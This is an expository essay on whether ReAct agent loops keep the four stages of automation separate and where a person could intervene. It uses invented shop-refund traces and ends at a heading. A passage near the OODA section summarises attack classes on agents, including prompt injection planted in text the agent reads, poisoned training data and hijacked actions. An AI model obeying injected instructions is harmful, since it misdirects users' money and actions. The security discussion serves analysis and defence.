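# ReAct-style agent loops and the four stages of automation: whether they fuse, and where a person can step in

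## The four stages of automation and the ReAct loop

The four-stage model of automation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It divides the functions a machine can take over from a person into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying the decision out. ReAct, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting", is a design for AI agents in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling outside tools, such as a search engine or a payment system.

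The framework was developed around cockpits and control rooms, where different pieces of equipment often handle different functions and a designer can automate one while leaving the next to a person. In a ReAct agent, one language model writes both the reasoning and the commands. It matters in practice whether the four stages are still separate parts of the agent's work, because a person who wants to stop a mistake needs a chance to step in after the agent has chosen an action and before it carries it out.

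Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer customers' emails, and the shop's rule is that a customer can have a replacement or a refund, but not both. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $80 back. The agent looks up the order and refunds the $80, although the record it retrieved shows that the shop posted a replacement kettle a week earlier.

### Four stages, each with its own level

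Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for choosing which system functions to automate, and how far. They divide these functions into four classes, or stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, involves all four stages. In information acquisition, it interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and registers their distance and altitude. In information analysis, it projects the aircraft's paths and estimates the time to closest approach. In decision and action selection, if another aircraft will come too near, it selects a manoeuvre and issues an instruction to climb or descend. In action implementation, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand on most aircraft,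 though the autopilot can do it on some Airbus models. The same stages apply to a chemical plant, where sensors read a reactor's temperature, a trend display extrapolates it, an advisory program recommends more cooling, and a person or a machine opens the valve.

Each of the four stages has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system means giving a level for each stage. When a pilot is flying, for example, TCAS acquires and analyses information almost fully automatically and recommends a single manoeuvre, but the pilot carries it out.

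For decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had drawn up in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. From level 5 upwards the scale covers when the machine may execute as well as how much of the choosing it does, so even the paper that set out the four stages did not separate deciding from acting as cleanly as their names suggest.

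A designer uses the model by picking a level of automation for each stage and then examining how that choice affects the people who remain in the system. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design primarily by how it affects the operator's mental workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it leads to complacency towards the machine or loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary tests. The effects on people come first because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work rather than simply reducing their work. In the shop's case, the designer would have to consider what the clerk who used to issue refunds now does all day, and whether she would notice a wrong refund.

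Parasuraman and colleagues called the four-stage sequence a gross simplification of human information processing, but kept it because it was useful for design. They noted that in most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and that they could also be described as repeating cycles of perception and action. Overlap alone therefore cannot disqualify an AI agent from a four-stage description, since by their account the stages overlap in people too.

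Later work emphasised the boundary between analysis and decision. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and compared systems by their degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more of any one stage. While the automation worked, a higher degree was associated with better performance and, less clearly, with lower workload. But people coped worse when it failed, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. These losses seemed most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting the action.

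Researchers disagree about how far that result applies to working systems. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models were of little use there in predicting how well operators performed. They were replying to David Kaber, and agreed with him that research should move from constrained, artificial settings to the problems that designers of real systems face. Based on the pooled experiments, the boundary between analysis and decision is a good place to look for problems, but this is not a law that can predict what will happen at a refund desk.

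### Thoughts as actions

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from a standard description of an agent in an environment. At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set $A$ of possible actions. Its choice depends on its context, the record of everything it has observed and done so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, gives the probability of each action $a_t$ in the context $c_t$. This definition doesn't require language, so it fits a chess program as well as a shopping agent.

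An agent can struggle to choose the right action when that action follows from the context only through a long inference, which the agent has to make in a single step. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent in a text-based household game that needs a pepper shaker. Its context already contains enough to conclude that the shaker is not in the sink, but the agent, which can only act, fails to draw that conclusion and keeps issuing actions that make no sense.

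Their remedy was to enlarge the set of actions. The new set is $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so that writing a piece of text now counts as an action alongside searching or clicking. Yao and colleagues call an action from $L$ a thought. A thought does not affect anything outside the model, so the environment has nothing to send back, and no observation follows. Only the context changes:

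$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

After an outside action, by contrast, the context grows by both the action and the resulting observation. A thought helps at the next step, because the model can then draw on a conclusion it has written down. In the shop example, the model might write that the kettle arrived broken and therefore qualifies for a refund. That sentence costs the shop nothing, but it is in the context when the model generates the command to pay.

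This formalism separates what stays in the context from what reaches outside it, but it does not separate actions that only read information from actions that change something. That difference hardly mattered in the question-answering experiments of Yao and colleagues, because the model had three harmless tools for using Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, or the names of five similar articles if that one did not exist. "Lookup" found the next sentence containing a given phrase, like a browser's find function. "Finish" ended the task with an answer. The shop's agent, however, has a tool that reads an order and a tool that pays out money, and $A$ includes both without distinguishing between them.

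Since $L$ is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn useful thoughts from scratch, so Yao and colleagues used a model that already had a strong command of language. They prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with a few worked examples and left its weights unchanged. Six examples were enough for HotpotQA, whose questions require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages, and three were enough for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. People wrote each example by hand, including the thoughts.

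On these two tasks the model generated a thought before every action, so the record repeated a cycle of thought, action and observation. Some thoughts broke a question into parts or extracted a fact from a page. Others compared two dates, reworded a failed search or put the final answer together. The household game and a simulated shopping site needed many more actions. There the thoughts were sparse, and the model determined where they appeared. This loop outscored acting without thoughts on all four benchmarks, and its designers also showed that a person could redirect an agent by editing its thoughts.

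### The harness

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software has to take that text and do something with it, and engineers call this software the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the details stripped out and the shop's refund put in, the loop is short:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's email
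repeat:
    output  = model(context)          # a thought, then a tool call or a message
    context = context + output
    if output has no tool call:
        send the message to the customer and stop
    result  = run(tool call)          # any money moves on this line
    context = context + result        # the observation
```

On the first pass, the model generates a thought and a tool call, which is structured text that specifies an outside operation and its inputs, in this case the order lookup. The harness runs the lookup and adds the order record, including its line about the replacement kettle, to the context. On the second pass, the model generates the thought that the kettle qualifies and a call to refund $80, which the harness also runs. On the third pass, the model generates a message telling the customer about her refund, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

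Developers who build on a commercial model write the harness's half themselves. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a page for users of its Claude models, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model outputs the name of a weather tool and the input "Paris". The developer's program must then fetch the temperature and send it back in a second request before the model can write its answer.

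Bolin explains that Codex's harness sends the record again with every request, so Codex does not rely on the model's side to store anything between passes. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the record includes the model's reasoning as well as its tool calls and their results. The context $c_t$ in the formalism corresponds to this growing list in the software. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, so when the list passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far, partly in encrypted form. An agent deep in a long task may therefore be working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

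The loop normally stops when the model generates no further tool call. Harnesses can also limit the number of steps. In one variant of their method, Yao and colleagues gave the agent seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, after which it fell back on reasoning without tools. When a run ends normally, the closing message may answer the request or ask the user a question. Bolin points out that this message is often a minor part of what the agent has produced. A coding agent's main output is the files it has changed, and the shopping agent's is the payment.

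### From prompt to built-in loop

In the 2022 experiments, the prompt contained the ReAct pattern. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still treats ReAct as the canonical loop for tool use by prompting, and it traces the methods that followed. Prompted loops were slow, used many tokens and tended to break on complex tasks. From 2023, researchers trained models on examples of tool use, so that the skill was stored in the weights. From 2024, they increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out sequences of thoughts and tool calls and training strengthens those that lead to good results.

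Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, at first did all of that reasoning in one block at the start. Anthropic's version, extended thinking, worked this way. For long chains of tool calls, Anthropic supplemented it with a tool named "think", which let the model write a ReAct thought as a tool call. The model could use it to check partway through whether it had the information it needed, without fetching or changing anything.

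Interleaved thinking makes the workaround part of the model's normal operation by letting the model reason again after each tool result. In Anthropic's example, a business has sold 150 units at $50 each, and the user wants the total revenue and a comparison with the average month. With or without interleaving, the model calls a calculator, queries a database, and reports that $7,500 is 44% above the average of $5,200. Without interleaving, it thinks only at the start, and its second response contains only the database query. With interleaving, it also thinks after each of the two tool results.

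Current Claude models can think between tool calls without any special setting, and according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to think. Some responses contain no thinking, which resembles the sparse thoughts of ReAct in 2022, though the placement of thoughts now presumably comes from training rather than from a few examples in the prompt. Among older models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as having no interleaved thinking, and Claude Opus 4.6 as having it only in the mode where the model sets its own amount of thinking. On some models a developer can also force a tool call, and the response then starts with the call, without a thought before it.

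The rule for updating the context has barely changed. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, the model's response pauses at a tool call, the developer's program returns the result along with the earlier thinking, unaltered, and the model continues the same response. Access to the thoughts has changed, however. In 2022 they were plain text. Claude's interface now returns at most a summary written by a different model, and most recent models by default return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Bolin shows Codex handling its reasoning in much the same way, with a readable summary and the rest encrypted.

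### Tokens, steps and episodes

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Software converts the prompt into a sequence of integers, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates its output one token at a time, with each new token depending on all those before it. The model generates both thoughts and tool calls this way, so the sentence about the kettle qualifying for a refund and the command that refunds it are adjacent parts of a single sequence.

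A step is one generation by the model, any tool calls at the end of it, and the observations they return. This matches the "thought-action-observation" steps of Yao and colleagues, but not the index $t$ in their formulas, which moves forward even when the model produces only a thought. The last step of a run ends in a message instead of a tool call, so it has no observation.

An episode is all the steps between a person's request and the moment the agent hands control back. Bolin calls this a turn and notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. But "turn" doesn't always mean the same thing. Anthropic counts a whole loop of tool calls as one assistant turn, yet in its walkthrough of the Paris weather example, it describes one such loop as a "two-turn" round trip.

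The mistaken refund takes one episode of three steps and perhaps a few hundred tokens. The agent sends the money in the second step and doesn't message anyone until the third.

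## Labelling an agent's trace with the four stages

A trace is the written record of an agent's run, with each thought, action and observation on its own line. If the four stages remain separate in the agent's work, a reader should be able to label each line of a trace with one stage. Yao and colleagues printed several traces short enough to try this on. In one, the agent answers a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. It has to find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

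This trace is one of the handwritten examples from the HotpotQA prompt. A model's own traces are usually messier, so labels that are hard to apply here are unlikely to be easier to apply to those.

In the table below, a line counts as acquisition if it brings information into the context, analysis if it draws a conclusion from information already there, decision if it settles what to do next, and implementation if it carries something out through a tool. A tool call counts as decision only if it settles something that no earlier thought had settled.

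| Line | Content | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | Decision |
| Action 1 | Search "Colorado orogeny" | Implementation and acquisition |
| Observation 1 | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado | Acquisition |
| Thought 2 | The passage doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look that up | Analysis and decision |
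| Action 2 | Look up "eastern sector" | Implementation and acquisition |
| Observation 2 | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains | Acquisition |
| Thought 3 | The sector reaches the High Plains, so search for their elevation | Analysis and decision |
| Action 3 | Search "High Plains" | Implementation and acquisition |
| Observation 3 | The name can mean either of two regions | Acquisition |
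| Thought 4 | Search for the High Plains of the United States instead | Decision |
| Action 4 | Search "High Plains (United States)" | Implementation and acquisition |
| Observation 4 | The High Plains rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft | Acquisition |
| Thought 5 | The plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 ft, so that is the answer | Analysis and decision |
| Action 5 | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | Decision and implementation |

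Six of the fourteen lines, the four observations and Thoughts 1 and 4, take a single label. In Thought 4, the agent has just learned that two regions are called the High Plains, and it picks the American one, presumably because the question is about Colorado. That inference is analysis, but it doesn't appear in the trace, so Thought 4 is labelled only as a decision.

### Thoughts that conclude and choose

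Thoughts 2, 3 and 5 each get two labels, analysis and decision. In Thought 3, the agent concludes from the observation above it that the eastern sector reaches the High Plains, and uses that fact to choose the next search. The conclusion and the choice are in separate sentences, as in Thought 2, so a reader who labels sentences instead of lines can give each its own stage. In Thought 5 they share a sentence, but the word "so" marks where the analysis ends and the decision begins.

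The boundary between analysis and decision is harder to find in text that a model generated. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a simulated shopping site was looking for an ottoman bench. In one thought it noted a size and a colour among the options and added that the item "seems good to buy". Those words are analysis if they mean that the bench fits the shopper's instructions, but a decision if they mean that the agent is going to buy it. Nothing in the sentence marks the change from one to the other.

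Yao and colleagues sort thoughts into kinds, but their kinds do not separate analysis from decision either. One kind is a thought that adjusts a plan when something goes wrong, which normally includes both a finding that the old plan failed and a choice of a new one. They also use one thought from the household game as an example of both planning and common-sense knowledge.

### Searches that act in order to learn

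Actions 1 to 4 get two labels for a different reason. Each is implementation because the harness carries out a command in the outside world, and acquisition because the command's purpose is to fetch information.

This difficulty is older than language models. TCAS has to interrogate a nearby aircraft to learn where it is, and the interrogation still counts as acquisition because of its purpose. A reader could label an agent's search by its purpose in the same way.

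In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) call these epistemic actions, a term from cognitive science for actions that improve the basis for a later choice, such as turning an object round to see its other side. They distinguish three modes for agents: acquiring missing evidence, transforming available evidence, and probing a system to provoke a revealing response. All four searches in the Colorado trace acquire missing evidence, so each is plain acquisition when labelled by purpose.

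Sometimes the environment's designer has done the labelling in advance. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how five models use their steps in a simulated environment where the commands are to move, scan, measure and interact. Scanning and measuring are separate commands, so the study could count information-gathering steps without interpreting the agents' thoughts. The agents generally gathered information early, then switched to navigation and targeted interaction.

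An action's purpose can differ from its effect, though, and the difference matters when an agent probes a system. Suppose the shop's agent is unsure whether a charge is a duplicate, so it submits a refund to see whether the payment system will reject it. The purpose of that call is acquisition, but if the payment system accepts it, the shop has still refunded the money. Labelling by purpose alone would put this call in the same class as a Wikipedia search.

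### The finish action, with and without thoughts

Action 5 delivers the answer that Thought 5 settled on, so it is implementation. But "finish" also ends the run, and no thought in the trace mentions stopping, so the decision to stop searching and the act of stopping both happen in that line.

How many stages a line covers also depends on the lines around it. To test what thoughts contribute, Yao and colleagues wrote a second version of each worked example with the thoughts removed. In the Colorado example, this leaves the same five actions and four observations. Action 3 is still a search for "High Plains", with identical text, but it now comes directly after the passage that mentions them. Choosing that search required extracting the name from the passage and deciding to pursue it, and neither step has its own line anymore. By the rule used in the table, the search therefore takes the labels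 analysis and decision as well as implementation and acquisition.

A third version keeps only the reasoning. A single thought states that the sector extends into the High Plains and that the plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 ft, and the answer follows. No line brings in outside information, so the trace has no acquisition stage to label. A model answering in this style has to draw such facts from what it learned in training.

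### A double charge of £40

The Colorado agent could do no damage, and it made no mistakes. The kettle refund went wrong because the agent passed over the line about the replacement, and a reader cannot label a sentence that the agent never wrote. In another invented case from the same shop, the mistake appears in the trace.

A customer emails a shop to say it has charged her card £40 twice, and she asks for one payment back. She bought two identical lamps, two days apart, and has forgotten the first. The agent looks up her orders, reads the two charges, wrongly concludes that they belong to one order, and calls the refund tool.

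| Line | Content | Stage | The error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Customer reports a double charge of £40 | Acquisition | Her claim is mistaken |
| Thought 1 | Check her orders | Decision | |
| Action 1 | Look up the orders on her account | Implementation and acquisition | |
| Observation 1 | Order 2291, £40, 3 May; order 2304, £40, 5 May | Acquisition | The record is correct |
| Thought 2 | Both charges belong to one order, so she should get £40 back | Analysis and decision | **Enters here, in the analysis** |
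| Action 2 | Refund the charge of 5 May | Decision and implementation | Becomes a payment |
| Observation 2 | The payment system confirms the refund | Acquisition | |
| Message | The shop has returned the duplicate payment | Decision and implementation | Reaches the customer |

Action 2 gets the decision label because the thought before it settled only the amount, and the call also settles which of the two charges to reverse. The closing message also gets the decision label because sending it ends the run, as with the Colorado agent's finish action.

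The agent's error first appears in the opening words of Thought 2, which contradict the two order numbers in Observation 1. If those words were true, everything after them would be correct. A shop that has charged twice for one order owes the customer a refund, £40 is the right amount, and the payment system carried out the command it received. An auditor who checked only whether the decision followed the shop's rules would find no error.

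The four labels are useful here because they locate the fault in the analysis. They also show that the decision follows in the same sentence and the refund call in the same step, so the agent gets no new observation that might have corrected it before the call.

The agent's own mistake begins with Thought 2, because the order record contained what it needed to correct the customer. But the error could also be traced to her email. "Double charge" is a conclusion she drew before the agent had read anything, so labelling the email as acquisition hides her faulty analysis.

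One could also blame the agent for deciding to refund when it should have looked again. Liu and colleagues point out that evidence can be present in a form that hides what matters. Two charges for the same amount, two days apart, are easy to read as a duplicate. If the agent had grouped the charges by order number, which they call a transforming action, it would have seen two groups of one charge each. On this account, the fault is a missing line between Observation 1 and Thought 2, so the trace has no line to label, as with the kettle omission.

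Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of their agent's wrong answers on HotpotQA by hand, without trying to separate analysis faults from decision faults. Searches that returned nothing useful, a category that corresponds to acquisition, accounted for 23% of the failures. Nearly half went into "reasoning error", which covers wrong inferences and also cases where the agent kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions because it could not work out what to do next. The lamp refund would fall into that category whether the reader blamed the analysis or the decision.

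### Observe, orient, decide, act

Another scheme for labelling a trace is the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it to describe how fighter pilots make decisions, and engineers have long applied it to AI and robotics. Its phases line up roughly with acquisition, analysis, decision and implementation. The main difference is that Boyd's scheme is a cycle, in which acting changes the situation and leads to the next observation.

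The OODA loop makes searches easier to label. A search is an act, and the passage it returns is what the agent observes next, so each line of the trace gets one label and nobody has to work out what the search was for.

But the refund is also an act in ReAct's terms, so the order lookup and the payment get the same label, though one reads a record and the other sends out £40. The four-stage labels differ, because the lookup counts as both acquisition and implementation, while the refund counts only as implementation. That distinction is more useful to the person at the refund desk, and it is worth the awkward double label.

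The OODA loop doesn't make the other hard lines any easier to label. Thought 2 combines orienting and deciding in one sentence, and the finish action combines deciding and acting in one command. A scheme with more stages doesn't separate them either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses an eight-stage loop as a common reference for attacks and defences. Reasoning, action selection, execution and observation are separate stages, and a stage can run many times. The loop also has a retrieval stage for information that the agent pulls from a document store or its memory, so a search might count as retrieval or execution, depending on how the engineers connected the source.

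| Hard line | Four stages | OODA loop | Eight-stage loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or order lookup | Implementation and acquisition | Act | Execution or retrieval |
| Thought that concludes and chooses | Analysis and decision | Orient and decide | Reasoning and action selection |
| Refund call | Decision and implementation | Decide and act | Action selection and execution |
| Finish action | Decision and implementation | Decide and act | Action selection and execution |

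Researchers have mostly applied the OODA loop to language models for purposes other than labelling traces. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) sort security risks by phase. They put prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, under "observe"; poisoned training data under "orient"; objectives that do not match what people want under "decide"; and the hijacking of the agent's actions under "act".

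Two of their points complicate labelling a trace line by line. They describe orientation as the model's view of the world, which an attacker can influence months before anyone deploys the agent. If so, part of the orienting behind Thought 2 happened in training, and no line of the trace records it. They also argue that each tool has its own OODA loop, which "nests, interleaves, and races" with the others. If the shop's order lookup were itself an agent, Action 1 would be one line in the main agent's trace and a complete cycle in the tool's.

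They add that each tool call "trusts prior stages implicitly", and the refund is an example. The call doesn't record why the agent thinks the money is due, so the payment system can't catch the mistake in Thought 2 unless the shop has built in a check. This customer made an honest mistake, but a dishonest one could have sent the same email.

*Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) assigns the phases to whole types of system. It describes six levels of language-model system for use in social science. A plain model, which produces text on request, only acts. With memory it also observes, with goals it also orients, and once it has tools and can plan, it goes through the full cycle. In the paper's email example, a model at the lowest level summarises a message when asked, while a fully agentic system monitors the inbox, resolves calendar conflicts and starts follow-ups unprompted.

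Producing text counts as acting in their scheme, so a strict reader would have to label every thought "act". Yao and colleagues also count thoughts as actions, but this is useless for labelling traces because every line the model generates gets the same label.

### Published attempts

No published work seems to have labelled a language-model agent's trace with the four stages, but the literature is large and growing fast, so one could easily have gone unnoticed. Several works come close.

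*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, cites the model of Parasuraman and colleagues as background but uses the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), whose five levels depend on the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything the agent does, and at level 4 the user is an approver whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. An agent gets one level for all of its work, so the order lookup and the refund get the same level unless a designer has singled out refunds as risky.

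*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) applies the four stages to a person who uses AI for advice, concentrating on analysis and decision selection. In one design it discusses, the AI presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any, and the person decides. The boundary between analysis and decision is easy to find in this design because it is also the boundary between the machine and the person.

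The same is true of the example used to teach the model in *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu's slides for a course on interaction design. On the ten-point scale, Google Maps scores 8 to 9 for acquisition and for analysis, 4 for decision because it suggests a route and the user picks, and 1 to 2 for action because the user drives. The shop's agent would score near the top on all four, so the scores would not help tell its stages apart.

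*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) divides the work of a language-model agent into planning and execution rather than the four stages. Its agent writes a complete step-by-step plan before acting, then turns the plan into tool calls. The paper argues that this is clearer for users than an agent that closely binds planning and execution, as the shop's agent does. At the start, the shop's agent planned only to check the customer's orders. The refund first appears in Thought 2, one line before the call that paid it.

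## What interleaving adds to performance

A team that wanted a clearer boundary between deciding and acting could make its agent do all its thinking before calling any tools, but it would lose whatever performance the agent gains from thinking between calls. Researchers have run many related comparisons, but only those that move the thoughts to the start of the run test interleaving itself. Others remove the thoughts altogether, or delete old thoughts from the context while the agent goes on writing new ones.

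### Removing the thoughts

Yao and colleagues compared the full ReAct prompt with versions that kept only the actions, only the reasoning (known as chain of thought), or only the questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly or tasks completed. ALFWorld is the household game and WebShop is the simulated shopping site.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
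|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

On the two question sets, ReAct scored about two points higher than acting alone. On HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than chain of thought, which had no access to Wikipedia. The best HotpotQA result, 35.1%, came from the ReAct variant that fell back on reasoning without tools. In that fallback, the model generated 21 chains of thought and gave the most common answer.

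The gains were much larger on the two interactive tasks. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts on 134 unseen games, which makes both methods look better than they typically were. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, but even its worst prompt scored 48%, above the best result for acting only. On WebShop, each method was given one worked example and tested on 500 shopping instructions. Expert humans completed 59.6% of them.

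The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. Yao and colleagues tested a version of ReAct on ALFWorld in which the thoughts only described the current state of the game and what remained to be done. With its best prompt, this version reached 53%, well short of ReAct's 71%. Its agents often misjudged when they had finished a subgoal, or did not work out where an object was likely to be.

Interleaving also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues sorted 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's, while reasoning errors accounted for 16% of chain of thought's failures and 47% of ReAct's. The two methods failed on a similar proportion of questions, so ReAct probably made more reasoning errors overall, not just a larger share. Yao and colleagues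 attributed this to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which gave the model less freedom in how it reasoned. Some of the errors were repeated steps, which they suspected came partly from always choosing the most likely next token.

These comparisons support giving an agent thoughts, especially when it has to take many actions. They provide little evidence about where the thoughts should go, because the acting-only agent had none.

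### Moving the thoughts to the start

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the placement of thoughts directly. They gathered all the thoughts in each ALFWorld example into one opening thought. Since an agent cannot know at the start where an object will turn up, they reworded the thoughts as general instructions, such as what to do once it has found the spray bottle. For the shop's agent, the equivalent would be an opening instruction to look up the order and refund the customer unless a replacement has gone out.

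They also varied the content of the thoughts and the choice of examples. In one version, they replaced every thought with a stock prompting phrase that had no information about the task. In another, both worked examples came from a different type of task, such as examining an object when the agent's job was to put one somewhere. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Model | Original ReAct examples | One opening thought | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task type |
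|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better with a single opening thought than with interleaved ones. Placebo thoughts hardly hurt the two GPT-3.5 models and seemed to help GPT-4. Examples from a different task, however, badly hurt every model's performance, even though the tasks share a household and most actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's gains come from neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts. They think the model imitates worked examples that closely resemble the task, which they call approximate retrieval, and they see no sign that it reasons.

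The results for Claude Opus fit this conclusion less well. With one opening thought, it did worse by four games out of 60, which could easily be chance. With placebo thoughts, its score fell from 34 games to 18, which is harder to dismiss as chance. At least one of the four models therefore seems to have used the content of its thoughts.

Similarity also cannot explain the gap between 45% and 71% in the 2022 result, because Yao and colleagues gave the acting-only agent the same worked examples with the thoughts removed. It may explain why both scores were as high as they were. The dependence on examples is not unique to interleaving either. When Verma and colleagues replaced both examples in the opening-thought version with examples of another task type, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4%.

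They changed only the examples in the prompt, so the agent still saw the result of each action before choosing the next and could still write thoughts along the way. The experiment shows that those models did not need interleaved thoughts in their examples, but not that an agent would do as well if it had to finish reasoning before seeing any results. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, before interleaved thinking became a standard part of training.

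Anthropic made a related comparison when it tested its "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the model must follow a company's policy. On the airline tasks, the model alone succeeded 37.0% of the time. Adding the think tool raised this only to about the level of extended thinking, where the model does all its reasoning at the start. The score reached 57.0% only when Anthropic also added examples to the prompt showing how to reason about the airline's rules.

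This fits Verma and colleagues' emphasis on examples. However, Anthropic does not report results for extended thinking with the same examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of where the thinking happens from the effect of the prompt. On the retail tasks, which had simpler rules, the think tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without any special prompt. Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or several independent ones. It recommended the tool for tasks such as a refund that depends on the result of an earlier lookup, but it now advises developers to use extended thinking instead in most cases.

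### Keeping earlier thoughts

Results from prompted models may not carry over to models trained to interleave. Yao and colleagues saw an early sign of this with smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA. ReAct was the worst of four methods when they prompted the models, but the best after they fine-tuned them on 3,000 successful runs.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 models on runs in which thoughts alternate with tool calls and results. In its technical report, MiniMax (2026) distinguishes this interleaved thinking from reasoning only before the first action and from reasoning afresh at every step without access to earlier thoughts. Its ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, compares interleaved thinking with reasoning afresh, where the software removes old thoughts from the context before each new step and leaves only the actions and observations.

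Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order, notes that the two charges have different order numbers, and then fetches the delivery records to check whether both parcels arrived. In the stripped version, it would see the order and delivery records at the next step but not its note. It could work out again from the records that the order numbers differ, or it could miss this.

In a post on interleaved thinking, MiniMax (2025) reported that keeping M2's earlier thoughts raised its score from 64 to 87 on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. The gains were smaller on the agent benchmarks GAIA (67.9 to 75.7) and xBench (66.0 to 72.0), and smallest on SWE-bench Verified (67.2 to 69.4), which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

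The 2026 report gives no numbers for the ablation but says the gains were particularly large for deep search and software engineering. The earlier figures support this for search but not for software engineering, though the report may be describing tests of a later model in the series.

The 23-point drop in customer service is large, but it measures the value of keeping earlier thoughts in the record, since the M2 model thinks between calls in both conditions. Some of the drop may have occurred because MiniMax had trained the model on records that included the thoughts, so records without them were unfamiliar. MiniMax also argues that an agent that does all its reasoning first cannot adapt to what it finds. This is plausible, but the ablation does not test that design.

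Stripping can happen by accident too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes MiniMax's explanation that a widely used OpenAI interface doesn't let applications send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Anthropic's interface does, but many applications built on it leave the reasoning out anyway. A shop could therefore run an agent that reasons before every call and loses that reasoning afterwards, even if nobody chose that design.

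He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, separately measured the effects of thinking before each tool call and of keeping earlier thoughts in the context. They trained small models to solve mostly mathematical problems with a code interpreter. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 15.0% when trained without thoughts and 38.3% when trained to think before each call. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was less than two percentage points. In a separate test on the 2025 AIME problems, keeping earlier thoughts in the context raised accuracy from 25.8% to 30.0%, and it helped on all seven benchmarks.

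They also found that when they allowed the model too few tokens per thought, it sometimes scored below the version without thoughts, especially on harder problems, because the reasoning was shallow or broke off partway. Their experiments did not include a model that thinks only at the start. The experiments also provide little evidence about refunds, because a wrong calculation in a code interpreter does no harm and the model can try again.

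### Thinking at only some steps

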